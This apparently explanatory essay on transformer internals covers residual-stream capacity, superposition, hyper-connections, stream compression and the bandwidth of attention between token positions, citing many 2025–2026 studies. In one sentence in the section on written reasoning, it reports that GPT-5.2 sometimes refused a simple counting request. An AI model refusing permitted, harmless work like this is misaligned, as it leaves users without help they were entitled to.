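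Keeping every write separate takes a lot of memory, so *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) groups the writes into blocks of eight. Later layers can choose between finished blocks but receive only the sum of the writes in each one. Similarly, head office had only a single defect rate for a whole plant.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a very large 93-layer model released in July 2026, also uses attention residuals. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes the improvement as consistent but small, and reports that it adds about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of use. Dilution therefore probably does a little harm in an ordinary residual stream. Part of the gain may have come from smoother training, since Chen and colleagues found that their method spread the training corrections more evenly across layers.

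### How much one position can hold

A large model might have a stream of 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits each, the raw size of the stream at one token position is

7,168 × 16 = 114,688 bits

Speech would take about 49 minutes to convey that much information at the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues measured, and almost two and a half hours at the 13 bits per second that Bergey and DeDeo found in conversation.

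The raw size is an upper bound on the information a later component can get from the stream. The last of a number's 16 bits may make no difference to the result. The Beam model stores its stream at 32 bits per number, which doubles the raw size but surely doesn't double the useful information. Interference between features reduces the usable amount further.

Widening the residual stream has a limited effect. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose stream is several times as wide as the input to each layer. The extra space can hold more information, but as González-Martínez and colleagues explain, each layer still reads a combination of the stream's contents that is only as wide as an ordinary layer input.

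In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a language model can recover from a single vector, or list of numbers. They put a vector where the first token's embedding would normally go and, leaving the model unchanged, adjusted the vector repeatedly until the model could reproduce a chosen passage from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, a single vector could hold a passage of 1,568 tokens, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

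A language model can predict much of an ordinary passage without help, so the number of tokens overstates what the vector contributes. Kuratov and colleagues also calculated the information gain:

information gain = bits of surprise without the vector − bits of surprise with it

The information gain was about 4,870 bits for passages from books and 4,540 for random words. Llama-3.1-8B has a stream of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits in raw size, so the usable part was about 7%. At 13 bits per second, conversation would take 84 minutes to carry the raw size and about six minutes to carry the information gain.

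Kuratov and colleagues used a rather lenient criterion for success, accepting 99% accuracy when the model was given the correct text before each token it had to predict. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens, where one mistake could ruin everything after it if the model had to continue from its own output. They therefore lengthened the passage one token at a time until they could no longer get a perfect copy. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, with an information gain of about 4,390 bits, so most of the capacity remained under the stricter test.

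It is less clear that a network's own parts could exchange this much. Tarasov and colleagues placed a crammed vector before the passage it encoded and asked Llama-3.1-8B to choose the best of four endings. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, although the model still had the full text. Blocking the vector's influence in the first several layers restored normal accuracy. The vector could make the model recite the passage, but it interfered with the model's ordinary use of the same information.

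Unpacking such a vector also takes many layers. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, a vector could hold 119 tokens. With eight layers it held 625, and with all 36 it held 774. A component near the end of a network couldn't pass on information this densely packed, because almost no layers would be left to decode it. The model also reproduces the passage one token at a time and uses the vector again for each one, so the 4,390 bits measure what the vector stores, not what passes between two layers in a single step.

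The vectors are also fragile. *CoRoVA* (2025) reports that small changes to a crammed vector often made the model produce a completely different text. In an ordinary forward pass, every layer adds something to the stream, so a message has to survive much larger changes.

For these reasons, the effective bandwidth between two components is probably far below 4,390 bits per position. But even one percent of that figure, 44 bits, would take more than three seconds to convey in conversation, while a model can complete a forward pass in a fraction of a second.

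### Whether all the layers use one code

The components of a network are trained together, unlike the treasurer and the engineer at the glue company, who learned their vocabulary from different people. Training measures the error in the model's final prediction and adjusts all the components at once, according to how each one affected that error. If a head in layer 3 writes in a slightly different direction from the one a neuron in layer 9 reads, training can adjust the head, the neuron or both.

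Crammed vectors show what the stream is like without this joint training. Tarasov and colleagues built vectors for 50 passages from a common set of 256 directions fitted to those passages, and each vector held 742 tokens on average. With the same directions, vectors for 50 new passages held fewer than nine tokens on average. The directions worked well only for the passages they had been fitted to, whereas the components of a trained model have to be able to use one another's outputs on new texts.

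In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts found that individual numbers in the stream change smoothly from one layer to the next, which is some direct evidence for a common code. Much of this smoothness follows from the addition formula, though, because a large total changes smoothly when each layer adds a modest amount to it, even if the layers use its entries in quite different ways.

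Evidence that the same directions matter at many depths is more convincing. Wang searched for directions that most attention heads share and picked two that carry information about a token's place in the text. Removing these two directions from the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-6.9B, at every layer, eliminated about 90% of the model's ability to continue a sequence it had already seen once. Removing two random dimensions had almost no effect. Removing the shared directions also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so they probably carry more than the signals needed for copying.

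Information isn't encoded the same way throughout the network. Tarasov and colleagues had to briefly retrain models after removing most of their layers, before they could test them. This suggests that the output stage can't read an early layer's state well without adjustment. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position information in the embeddings, but Wang found that almost no other heads do.

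A component can therefore be unaffected by much of the stream, just as the treasurer is unaffected by test records he never opens. During training, a small change to the component's weights is enough for it to start reading a new direction, whereas the treasurer would have to study adhesives to understand the test records.

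## Superposition and the usable width of the residual stream

A residual stream of 4,096 numbers has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If each component wrote in its own perpendicular direction, no write would interfere with reading another. But there are too few such directions, since the first half of a 50-layer transformer alone can have about 100 neurons per dimension.

Researchers measure what the residual stream carries by counting features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this name has occurred before", that the network represents as a direction. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a model with 4,096 dimensions could represent only 4,096 features, which seems far too few for all the people, places and programming commands a language model can discuss.

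### Storing more features than dimensions

One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not exactly perpendicular. Researchers had suggested this by 2020, and Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active, meaning present in the input, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and spread their directions like the corners of a pentagon.

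Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show why it pays to share when features are rare. Their simplest case has two features and a single number. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. The first adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. A reader can take a positive number to mean the first feature and a negative number to mean the second. It goes wrong only when both are active, because they then cancel to zero and it misses both:

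expected mistakes with sharing = 2p²

expected mistakes if only the first feature gets the number = p

If p is 1%, sharing causes 0.0002 mistakes per input and not sharing causes 0.01, which is fifty times as many.

A component that reads features in superposition from the residual stream needs a threshold to recover them well. If it can only multiply and add, it recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Neurons have a threshold, since they give little or no output until their input is large enough.

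Superposition can also destroy information completely. If three features point 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, a readout with a threshold can perfectly recover any one that is active alone. But if all three are equally active, they add up to zero, and the residual stream looks the same as when none is active. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats superposition as a trade-off in which a network represents more features but with some distortion.

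### Interference in 4,096 dimensions

Features overlap much less in a wide stream than in these small examples. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they point the same way. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or 0.016, which is an angle of about 89 degrees. A set of 100,000 random directions contains about five billion pairs, and on average fewer than one pair has a cosine larger than 0.1.

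Choosing feature directions more carefully would barely reduce their total overlap compared with choosing them at random. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on this total, which for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions works out to a typical cosine of 0.0153, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. Training can still reduce the harm by placing the larger overlaps between features that rarely occur together.

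Now suppose a component reads the direction of one feature while k others are active, all with a strength of 1. If the feature is itself active, the component receives

reading = 1 + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k

where each c is the cosine between the feature's direction and that of another active feature. If the feature is absent, the 1 becomes a 0 and the other terms remain. These terms are the interference. About half are positive and half negative, so they partly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of k:

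noise ≈ √k × 1/√d = √(k/d)

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give the same expression for the interference on a single reading. To see what it means in practice, suppose the stream stores 100,000 features and a neuron treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that its feature is active:

| Other active features (k) | Typical noise | Chance that an absent feature reads above 0.5 | False alarms across 100,000 features |
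|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none | none |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | about 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% | about 15,000 |

The noise formula includes the number of active features but not the number stored, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the stream. Storing more features only creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so the important limit is how many features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the favorable case as having far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of active ones.

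These figures describe typical noise. In the worst case, all 100 interfering features push the reading in the same direction and add 100/64, or 1.56, which is more than the signal itself. According to Shi and colleagues, a purely linear reader that must work for every possible combination of features needs a width that grows almost as fast as the square of k. A method that searches for the smallest set of features that could explain the whole state needs a width roughly proportional to k. A single neuron can't do that search, so a network presumably can't avoid occasional errors on unlucky combinations.

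### Computing with shared directions

Later components also have to combine features, for example to detect that a text is in French and also mentions a contract. Li and colleagues calculated how wide a stream must be for a layer of neurons to decide, for every pair of stored features, whether both are active. With m stored features, only a few of them active, the required width is about

d ≈ c × k × ln m

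The constant c lies between 2 and 16. It is smaller if the neurons' thresholds are set optimally, or if the whole layer only has to be free of errors almost every time, rather than have an average number of errors close to zero. These two requirements differ because one bad reading can cause errors in many pairs at once, so a rare failure can add a lot to the average.

Doubling the number of active features doubles the required width. The number of stored features, m, would have to rise from 100,000 to ten billion to have the same effect. For 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 stored features, the fuller versions of the formula allow roughly 17 to 26 active features. This limit is much lower than the table above suggests because the formula requires correct results for all five billion pairs. A real layer has thousands of neurons instead of billions, and could tolerate more active features.

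A network can generally store many more features than it can compute. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit that the number of yes-or-no outputs a network can compute from its inputs grows no faster than about the square of its width, under certain assumptions about its depth and parameters. The number of features it can store grows exponentially with width. *Compressed Computation* (2025) concludes from this gap that models face strong pressure to fit their computations into as few neurons as possible.

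Interference could also build up from layer to layer, as errors do along a chain of managers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two designs that prevent this. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors, which lets a network of width d emulate a sparse network of width about d^1.5. With 4,096 dimensions, the emulated width would be about 262,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after every stage, which brings the emulated width close to d².

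Because the feature can only be present or absent, a threshold can turn a reading of 0.84 into 1 and one of 0.16 into 0, removing the noise before the next stage. Errors therefore don't have to accumulate in the way van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn expected in a hierarchy. A manager usually can't correct a garbled report this way because the original could have said many different things, although a standard form with boxes to tick would limit the possibilities.

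These designs are possible, but trained networks may not use them. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks could compute absolute values in superposition, and suggested that real models are in effect noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that the result depends on how training penalizes errors. Small networks with more features than neurons neglected many features when training minimized squared errors. When training minimized the fourth power of errors, which makes one large error much worse than several small ones, the networks spread the error evenly over all features. The best alternative without shared neurons had about 26 times the error. Language models are trained with a different penalty, based on the probability they give to the correct token, so neither case applies to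 them directly.

### Widening the stream

Researchers usually don't know which features a trained language model has, so they can't estimate the noise by counting the active ones. Changing the model's width is a more direct way to test whether width limits it.

Making the stream wider in the ordinary way is expensive, because every head and MLP that reads it has to grow too. Hyper-connections avoid this by keeping several streams, usually four, at each token position. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, describe how a model with hyper-connections applies its attention heads or an MLP:

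1. The model takes a weighted sum of the four streams, which is as wide as one ordinary stream.
2. The heads or the MLP process this sum and produce an output of the same width.
3. The streams exchange content, so that each new stream is a weighted combination of the four old ones.
4. The model adds the output to every stream, using a different weight for each.

In symbols,

X_new = M X + w F(r X)

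where X is the set of four streams, r holds the reading weights, F is the work of the heads or the MLP, w holds the writing weights, and M is a four-by-four table of mixing weights. The model computes these weights partly from the streams themselves, so they vary from token to token. If each stream has 4,096 numbers, a position now holds 16,384.

The mixing in step 3 can make a deep model unstable because it is repeated so many times. If each repetition amplified a signal by 7%, 120 repetitions would multiply it by more than 3,000. Xie and colleagues measured a peak amplification of about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters, whose error suddenly rose about 12,000 training steps in.

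Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires that no entry in M be negative and that every row and column add up to 1. Mixing then produces weighted averages of the streams. Suppose two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and each keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's. The new values are 9.2 and 2.8, which still add up to 12. The peak amplification fell to about 1.6. It doesn't reach 1 because the procedure that adjusts the rows and columns stops after 20 rounds.

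Repeated averaging also makes the streams more alike, just as the rooms in Simon's building approach one temperature. In the example, the difference between the streams shrinks by a fifth at each step. Only new writes with unequal weights can keep them different.

In 27-billion-parameter models, Xie and colleagues found that using four streams lowered the loss, the average surprise at the next token, by 0.021 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Although this drop was small, the score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 43.8 to 51.0, and training took only 6.7% longer. In a preliminary test of the original hyper-connections, mixing between the streams accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total improvement. The gain therefore seems to depend on exchange between the streams as well as on extra room.

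Developers have since used the method in large models. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026) mention DeepSeek-V4 as an example in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters and four streams of 4,096 numbers each. During training, its developers had to lower the maximum writing weight from 2 to 1 because repeatedly amplifying the layers' outputs was producing extreme values.

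*xHC* (2026) reports that going from four streams to sixteen with mHC in a model with 2.5 billion parameters reduced the loss by only 0.006 while adding 32% to the training computation. If width were a severe constraint, the extra streams should have helped much more. According to the paper, the gain was small because each set of heads or MLP produces one output and all the streams receive scaled versions of it, so the extra streams hold little that the others lack.

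The xHC design gives each MLP more to write by combining its output with its outputs at neighboring token positions. It also updates only four of the sixteen streams at a time, which keeps the cost down, while every layer can still read all of them. A series of tests on a 10-billion-parameter model separates the effects:

| Version of the model | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| One stream | 2.029 |
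| Four streams (mHC) | 2.004 |
| Sixteen streams (mHC) | 1.998 |
| Sixteen streams with richer writes | 1.984 |
| Sixteen streams with richer writes, four updated at a time (xHC) | 1.983 |

The first three extra streams reduced the loss by 0.025, and the next twelve by only 0.006. Richer writes then reduced it by 0.014. At 18 billion parameters, an ordinary model averaged 40.6 on twelve benchmarks, mHC averaged 44.8 and xHC averaged 48.8. To reach the same loss as xHC, an ordinary model needed 1.5 times as much computation and mHC needed 1.19 times as much. Some of this advantage comes from the information about neighboring tokens rather than from the wider stream.

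Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, looked at how a model uses its extra streams. They trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams, numbered 0 to 3. At a chosen layer they set two of the streams to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then restored one of the two and calculated

recovery = 1 − (change with one stream missing / change with both missing)

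Restoring a single stream reversed 58% to 84% of the damage on average, depending on the pair. Streams 0 and 2 could largely substitute for each other. Other pairs were less balanced. In the pair of streams 1 and 3, restoring only stream 3 reversed 82% of the damage, while restoring only stream 1 reversed 67%. The researchers found no pair in which both streams were needed.

This amount of duplication fits the explanation in *xHC*, since streams that receive scaled versions of the same outputs will be similar. Peng and colleagues also found that the streams became more similar toward the final layer, as expected from repeated averaging. But their model was small and answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly. A more capable model might benefit more from separate streams.

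### When width is a severe limit

Liang and colleagues found a much larger effect in models that generate images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Developers can train it to predict either the clean image or the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise. Either prediction can be converted into the other.

The stream's width matters because of what it has to carry to the last layer. The models divided each image into patches of 768 numbers. Neighboring pixels in a clean image tend to be similar, so eight directions accounted for 90% of the variation between clean patches. Noise has no such regularity, so the velocity, which includes noise, needed 668 directions to account for the same share. Superposition is little help here because it relies on most features being absent most of the time, whereas noise is present in nearly every direction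 at once.

FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. With one stream, the models scored 10.19 when predicting clean images and 139.83 when predicting velocity. Using four mHC streams lowered the velocity score to 25.36 but the clean-image score only to 9.78, with almost no extra computation. Assigning each stream its own quarter of the patch lowered the velocity score to 13.25 at the same total width. Further changes, including the use of sixteen streams with smaller areas, lowered it to 8.07.

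The ordinary stream therefore had too little room for both the noise and the model's other work. One solution was to add room, and another was to give the noise a separate route. When Liang and colleagues added a simple connection from the input directly to the output, a model with one stream reached a score of 9.99. An office could do the same by sending bulky files straight to the person who needs them, instead of reading them aloud at every meeting on the way.

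### Narrowing the stream

The opposite experiment comes from attempts to train models on computers linked by ordinary internet connections. Each computer holds a group of layers and sends the residual stream to the next. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026) reduced the stream from 4,096 numbers to 40 or 32 at each transfer, compressing it about 100 or 128 times.

To send 40 numbers, the sending computer keeps the first 40 entries of the stream and discards the rest. A small network compresses the output of the last MLP to 40 numbers, and the computer adds these to the ones it kept. The receiving computer puts the resulting 40 numbers in the first entries of a new 4,096-number stream and fills the rest with zeros. A second small network expands the 40 numbers into an input for the next attention heads. At 16 bits each, the 40 numbers have a raw size of 640 bits, compared with 65,536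 for the full stream.

In the main tests, a model with two billion parameters had eight layers and a narrow transfer after every layer except the last. For this model and one with 3.5 billion parameters, the loss was about 0.24 to 0.30 nats higher with compression than without, so the probability given to the correct next token was about 21 to 26% lower in geometric average. For a model with eight billion parameters and six transfers, the penalty was about 0.15 nats, or 14%. Some of the gap at the lower compression reflects slower training, since Aboudib and colleagues compared models after the same training time.

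An earlier method was claimed to compress the stream 100 times with little or no harm, but when Aboudib and colleagues trained it for longer, its penalty grew to between 0.40 and 0.45 nats. Every method they tested had a penalty. Their own compressed model, trained with an optimizer called Muon, eventually matched an uncompressed one trained with the more common AdamW, but an uncompressed model trained with Muon was better still.

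The direct path for the first 40 entries was essential. A comparison model that sent everything through the small networks, using the same 40 numbers, hardly learned at all with AdamW. The two designs had equal raw bandwidth per token, so they differed in whether training could find a way to use it.

### Why widening helps little and narrowing hurts little

The two kinds of experiment seem to point in different directions, since models improve with a wider stream and yet still work with 1% of it. They become easier to reconcile when the changes are put on a common scale:

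| | Change in width | Doublings or halvings | Change in loss (nats) | Change per doubling or halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 4 times wider | 2 | −0.021 | −0.011 |
| Aboudib and colleagues | 102 times narrower | 6.7 | +0.24 to +0.30 | +0.036 to +0.045 |

Each halving reduced performance roughly three to four times as much as each doubling improved it. The ratio is only approximate because the models differed in size and training, but it is consistent with diminishing returns. The most useful few dozen dimensions apparently account for much of the models' ability to predict ordinary text. Thousands of others improve predictions by smaller and smaller amounts, probably because they mostly carry rarely needed features.

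The layers kept their usual working width in both cases. Only the amount of information carried between them changed, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen if each head or MLP had just 40 numbers to work with.

Loss may also understate the value of width, because it averages over all tokens, many of which are easy to predict. Four streams barely improved the loss but raised the BBH score by seven points, which suggests that difficult problems need more features at once than ordinary text does. Aboudib and colleagues didn't test their models on such problems. They also trained them on at most 26 billion tokens, whereas Motif 3 was trained on about 12.5 trillion. A model with more knowledge might lose more through a narrow transfer.

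### How the limit compares with an organization's

Each additional active feature in the residual stream makes the readings of all the others a little less precise. This is somewhat like the position of Williamson's chief executive, who knows less about each division as the company adds more.

However, the stream's components can all write to it at the same time. Two people who speak at once in a meeting are hard to follow, but 100 features can be active together in 4,096 dimensions with a typical noise of 0.16. Rare messages are also easier to accommodate in the stream, because a direction that means "glue that fails in the cold" causes no interference until something activates it. The glue company would have to pay someone to keep watching for the problem, or hope that the operator's warning reached the right person.

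The two limits differ greatly in size. Even a 40-number transfer, at 640 raw bits, would take 49 seconds to convey in conversation at 13 bits per second. The network makes such a transfer for every token at every boundary between groups of layers.

Interference also differs from a company's narrow channels because it affects any component that reads the residual stream, whichever component did the writing. Narrow channels divide a company because people on another floor hear less than those next door. Interference makes exchanges less precise without giving any group of components detailed information that the others lack. The three-dimensional channel that Merullo and colleagues found is closer to an organization's problem, because it restricted what particular heads could pass to one another while the rest of the stream had spare capacity.

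## How much information passes between token positions

Only attention heads carry information between token positions. In a contract of 10,000 tokens, anything the last position uses from the first page has to arrive through them. A wider residual stream lets each position hold more information, but it can't bring in any from the rest of the text.

A head computes a query from the stream at the current position and a key from the stream at each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position. As Merullo and colleagues explain, queries and keys control which tokens a head reads, and separate weights control what it moves. These other weights produce a list of numbers, called a value, at each position, and the head averages the values:

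result = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n

The attention weights w₁ to w_n add up to 1. If one key matches far better than the rest, the head copies the value from that position almost exactly. If many keys match equally well, the head blends their values.

Attention in these models gives each token position access to earlier positions but not later ones. If a question about a contract comes on the last page, the model processes the first page without any information about the question. A department has the same difficulty when it writes a report before anyone has asked a question, but a manager can later ask it to go through the records again. A later token position can only draw selectively on the values already computed at earlier positions and cannot change them.

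Token positions differ from departments in that the same heads and MLPs operate at all of them. If a network contained shards, each would be present at every position. Poor communication between positions would leave the whole network with less information about its input, but wouldn't separate the shards from one another.

### The most that one layer can carry

Researchers put an upper limit on this channel by imagining two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold half of the text and have to compute a layer's result together. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) restates an argument of this kind by Sanford and colleagues. Once Alice knows the query, she doesn't have to send her half of the text. For each head, she can send the weighted sum of her values and the total of her weights, and Bob can combine these with his own. The number of bits they exchange is roughly

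numbers per head × number of heads × bits per number

Thirty-two heads of 128 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, give 65,536 bits, the same as the raw size of a stream of 4,096 numbers at the same precision. The full bound also includes a factor that grows extremely slowly with text length.

A single layer can check whether any earlier number adds up to zero with the current one. If the current number is 7, the query can match a key for −7. Checking whether any two earlier numbers add up to zero with the current one is much harder, because each key describes one token and neither number can be identified as part of a match without the other. The number of bits needed grows with the length of the list, so a long enough list exceeds the capacity of any layer of fixed size. The proof covers only one layer, and the corresponding limit for several layers is a conjecture.

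This bound is too high to explain failures on short inputs. A list of 200 numbers below 1,000 takes about 2,000 bits, so 65,536 bits could hold more than thirty such lists.

### Summaries and lookups

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, proposed that trained models can accurately pass on far less than this. They described the limit with a simplified model of a transformer, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). It cuts the input at some point into a prefix and a suffix, and produces one token of output in three steps:

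1. One part reads only the prefix and writes a summary of *a* bits.
2. An attention function, which can read the suffix, decides for each prefix token separately whether to look it up. At most *b* tokens get through, and if it selects more, the choice among them is arbitrary.
3. A final part computes the answer from the summary, the looked-up tokens and the suffix.

The procedure has to work wherever the cut falls. Schnabel and colleagues call *a* the prefix bandwidth and *b* the attention bandwidth. The parts have unlimited computing power and access to every token's exact position, so within this model only missing information can cause a failure. A problem is easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, and hard otherwise.

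Suppose the input is a list of 1,000 ones and zeros followed by the question "What is entry 417?" Without lookups, the summary would need all 1,000 bits because the question could be about any entry, but with one lookup no summary is needed. Checking whether two long lists are identical takes one lookup and one bit of summary, because a single mismatch is enough to show that they differ.

For a majority vote over the same 1,000 entries, the summary only has to contain the number of ones so far, which takes 10 bits, since 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 values. But lookups are a poor substitute for the summary, because in a close vote any entry the model hasn't looked up could decide the result. If the model looked up 900 entries, the summary would still have to count the ones among the other 100, which takes 7 bits. Schnabel and colleagues proved that the summary has to grow with the logarithm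 of the list's length, even if the number of lookups grows almost as fast as the list.

Graph reachability needs much more. The input is a list of one-way links between points, followed by a question such as "Is there a path from point 5 to point 81?" The proof that this is hard goes roughly as follows:

1. Take 10 separate chains of 100 points each. Cut all the chains at the same place and reconnect the pieces in any order. There are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to do this.
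2. Any two of these arrangements lead from some starting point to different ends, so there is a question to which they give opposite answers.
3. The summary comes before the question. If two arrangements produced the same summary, the model would answer that question wrongly for one of them. The summary therefore needs a different version for each arrangement, or 22 bits.
4. A few lookups don't help. The start and end points don't reveal which links in the middle matter, and the graph can contain enough irrelevant links of the kind the attention function selects to use up all the lookups.

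With 100 longer chains, the summary needs about 525 bits. By the general theorem, the summary must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of links (times a logarithm), unless the number of lookups also grows at about that rate. Schnabel and colleagues suspect the true requirement is higher. They also showed that the problem stays hard even if the model has several rounds of lookups, as long as the number of rounds is fixed.

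### Tests on language models

Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family on tasks of size 6, 50, 100 and 200, with 100 examples of each. The models had to answer without written reasoning. Most models did well at every size on most of the easy tasks. On majority, reachability and finding two numbers that cancel a third, accuracy dropped as the tasks grew, and at size 200 no model did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

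The results were similar on more natural material. The models were much better at finding the one negative hotel review in a collection than at deciding whether most of the reviews were positive. They also had trouble following a value through a series of assignments in a computer program, which is a form of reachability.

These models all date from 2024, and several generations have followed. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on the three hard tasks at sizes from 5 to 101. Its accuracy still fell quickly to chance with reasoning turned off, but was nearly perfect with reasoning on, even at the lowest setting.

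Results on chains of inference are less consistent. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models can combine statements of the form "A is equivalent to B". DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning was wrong about 58% of the time when the answer depended on two linked statements, and about 85% when it depended on three. But *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that most of 16 models with downloadable weights could follow "A implies B, B implies C" for 64 steps with few or no errors. Five of them, designed to give short direct answers, made no errors even at 128 steps.

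The BAPO model can explain part of this difference. When a text contains a single chain in order, the summary only needs the latest conclusion, whereas a tangle of equivalences requires a search. BAPO doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 failed so often with just two links, which should take only a few lookups. The 85% error rate also suggests that DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to give one particular answer, since a model that only lacked the information could do better by guessing between yes and no.

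### Written reasoning and its price

Written reasoning lets a model put an intermediate result into the text, where every later position can look it up. Schnabel and colleagues proved that this can turn any hard problem that a computer can solve into a series of easy steps. Each step needs only a 2-bit summary and 3 lookups.

The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. The model writes out the entire tape after each of the machine's steps. Successive copies differ only near the machine's current position, so each new token depends on just a few earlier ones.

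Copying the tape so often would take something like a billion tokens for a simple Turing machine computing a majority vote over 1,000 entries. Tomlinson and colleagues describe a direct method that takes about 10,000 tokens, because it writes an updated running count of 10 binary digits after each entry. They also proved that if the bandwidth of each step is fixed, the number of tokens needed for majority, reachability or matching three numbers grows at least in proportion to the input. Following a chain of pointers takes fewer tokens, since the model writes only one per link.

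For these upper limits, Tomlinson and colleagues had to close a loophole in the original BAPO model. If the model first wrote out a second copy of the input, one side of any cut would contain a complete copy and could use its unlimited computing power to solve the problem alone. They therefore required the part that writes the summary to work within the same bandwidth limits as the rest.

GPT-5.2's use of reasoning tokens grew roughly in line with the size of the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for a majority vote or a matching problem of size 101, yet its accuracy on the larger majority votes was only about 75%. Some of these tokens are probably unnecessary. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked for a 200-word explanation, the model solved reachability and matching at size 101 almost perfectly.

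The theorem shows that suitable steps exist, but a model may not take them. When asked to count ones individually, GPT-5.2 sometimes refused or jumped to a wrong total. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) asked eight newer models whether a series of citations connected two scientific papers. When the path contained 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than chance, mostly because they answered "no". More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. Tran and Saparov suggest that the models often stop searching too early, although the text contains all the necessary facts.

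### Is the effective bandwidth a small constant?

Schnabel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the effective bandwidth between positions is "a small constant", regardless of the model's size. They don't know what causes the limit and suggest it might even help models generalize.

A majority vote over 200 entries needs a summary of only 8 bits. If the conjecture is literally true and the models failed because they couldn't pass on that much, their prefix bandwidth was less than the information two people exchange in a second of conversation. This is hard to believe, because a single vector can hold enough information to reproduce more than a thousand tokens.

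A more likely explanation is that attention has trouble passing on one exact number. The test lists had 201 entries, with 101 of one kind and 100 of the other. A head that averaged them would get 0.5025 or 0.4975, and a tiny error would reverse the answer. The same head could still pass on many approximate quantities at once, because each value vector contains many numbers. The effective bandwidth might therefore be very small for an exact count and much larger for approximate information.

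In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a row, which provides some evidence on what happens to a count inside the network. The models typically gave exact answers up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the highest was 627. Turning on reasoning did not change the median across 77 models, perhaps because a note such as "30 so far" doesn't show which of many identical items was the thirtieth.

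Two of Dai and Fan's findings are evidence against a simple limit on bits. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did, although the number of bits in a count doesn't depend on the punctuation. In six models that they examined internally, the early layers at the final position still contained a weakened signal of the count after the answers had started to go wrong. By the last layer, the signal had reversed, falling as the true count rose. Some of the information had therefore crossed between positions, but later layers failed to turn it into the right answer.

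This task is trivial in the BAPO model, where the position of every token is available and the count can be computed from the position of the last item. Real models evidently track positions less well. Schnabel and colleagues gave a similar explanation for poor results on one of their own easy tasks, checking whether two rows of ones and zeros both have a one in the same position.

Theory doesn't settle whether the limit is constant either. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) analyzes an idealized transformer with limited numerical precision. Rounding sorts the earlier positions into a fixed number of groups, and the model's processing of the later half of the text depends on those positions only through the number in each group. The information that has to pass between the two halves therefore grows with the logarithm of the text's length.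 This is very little information, but it isn't constant, and a majority vote requires growth at that rate.

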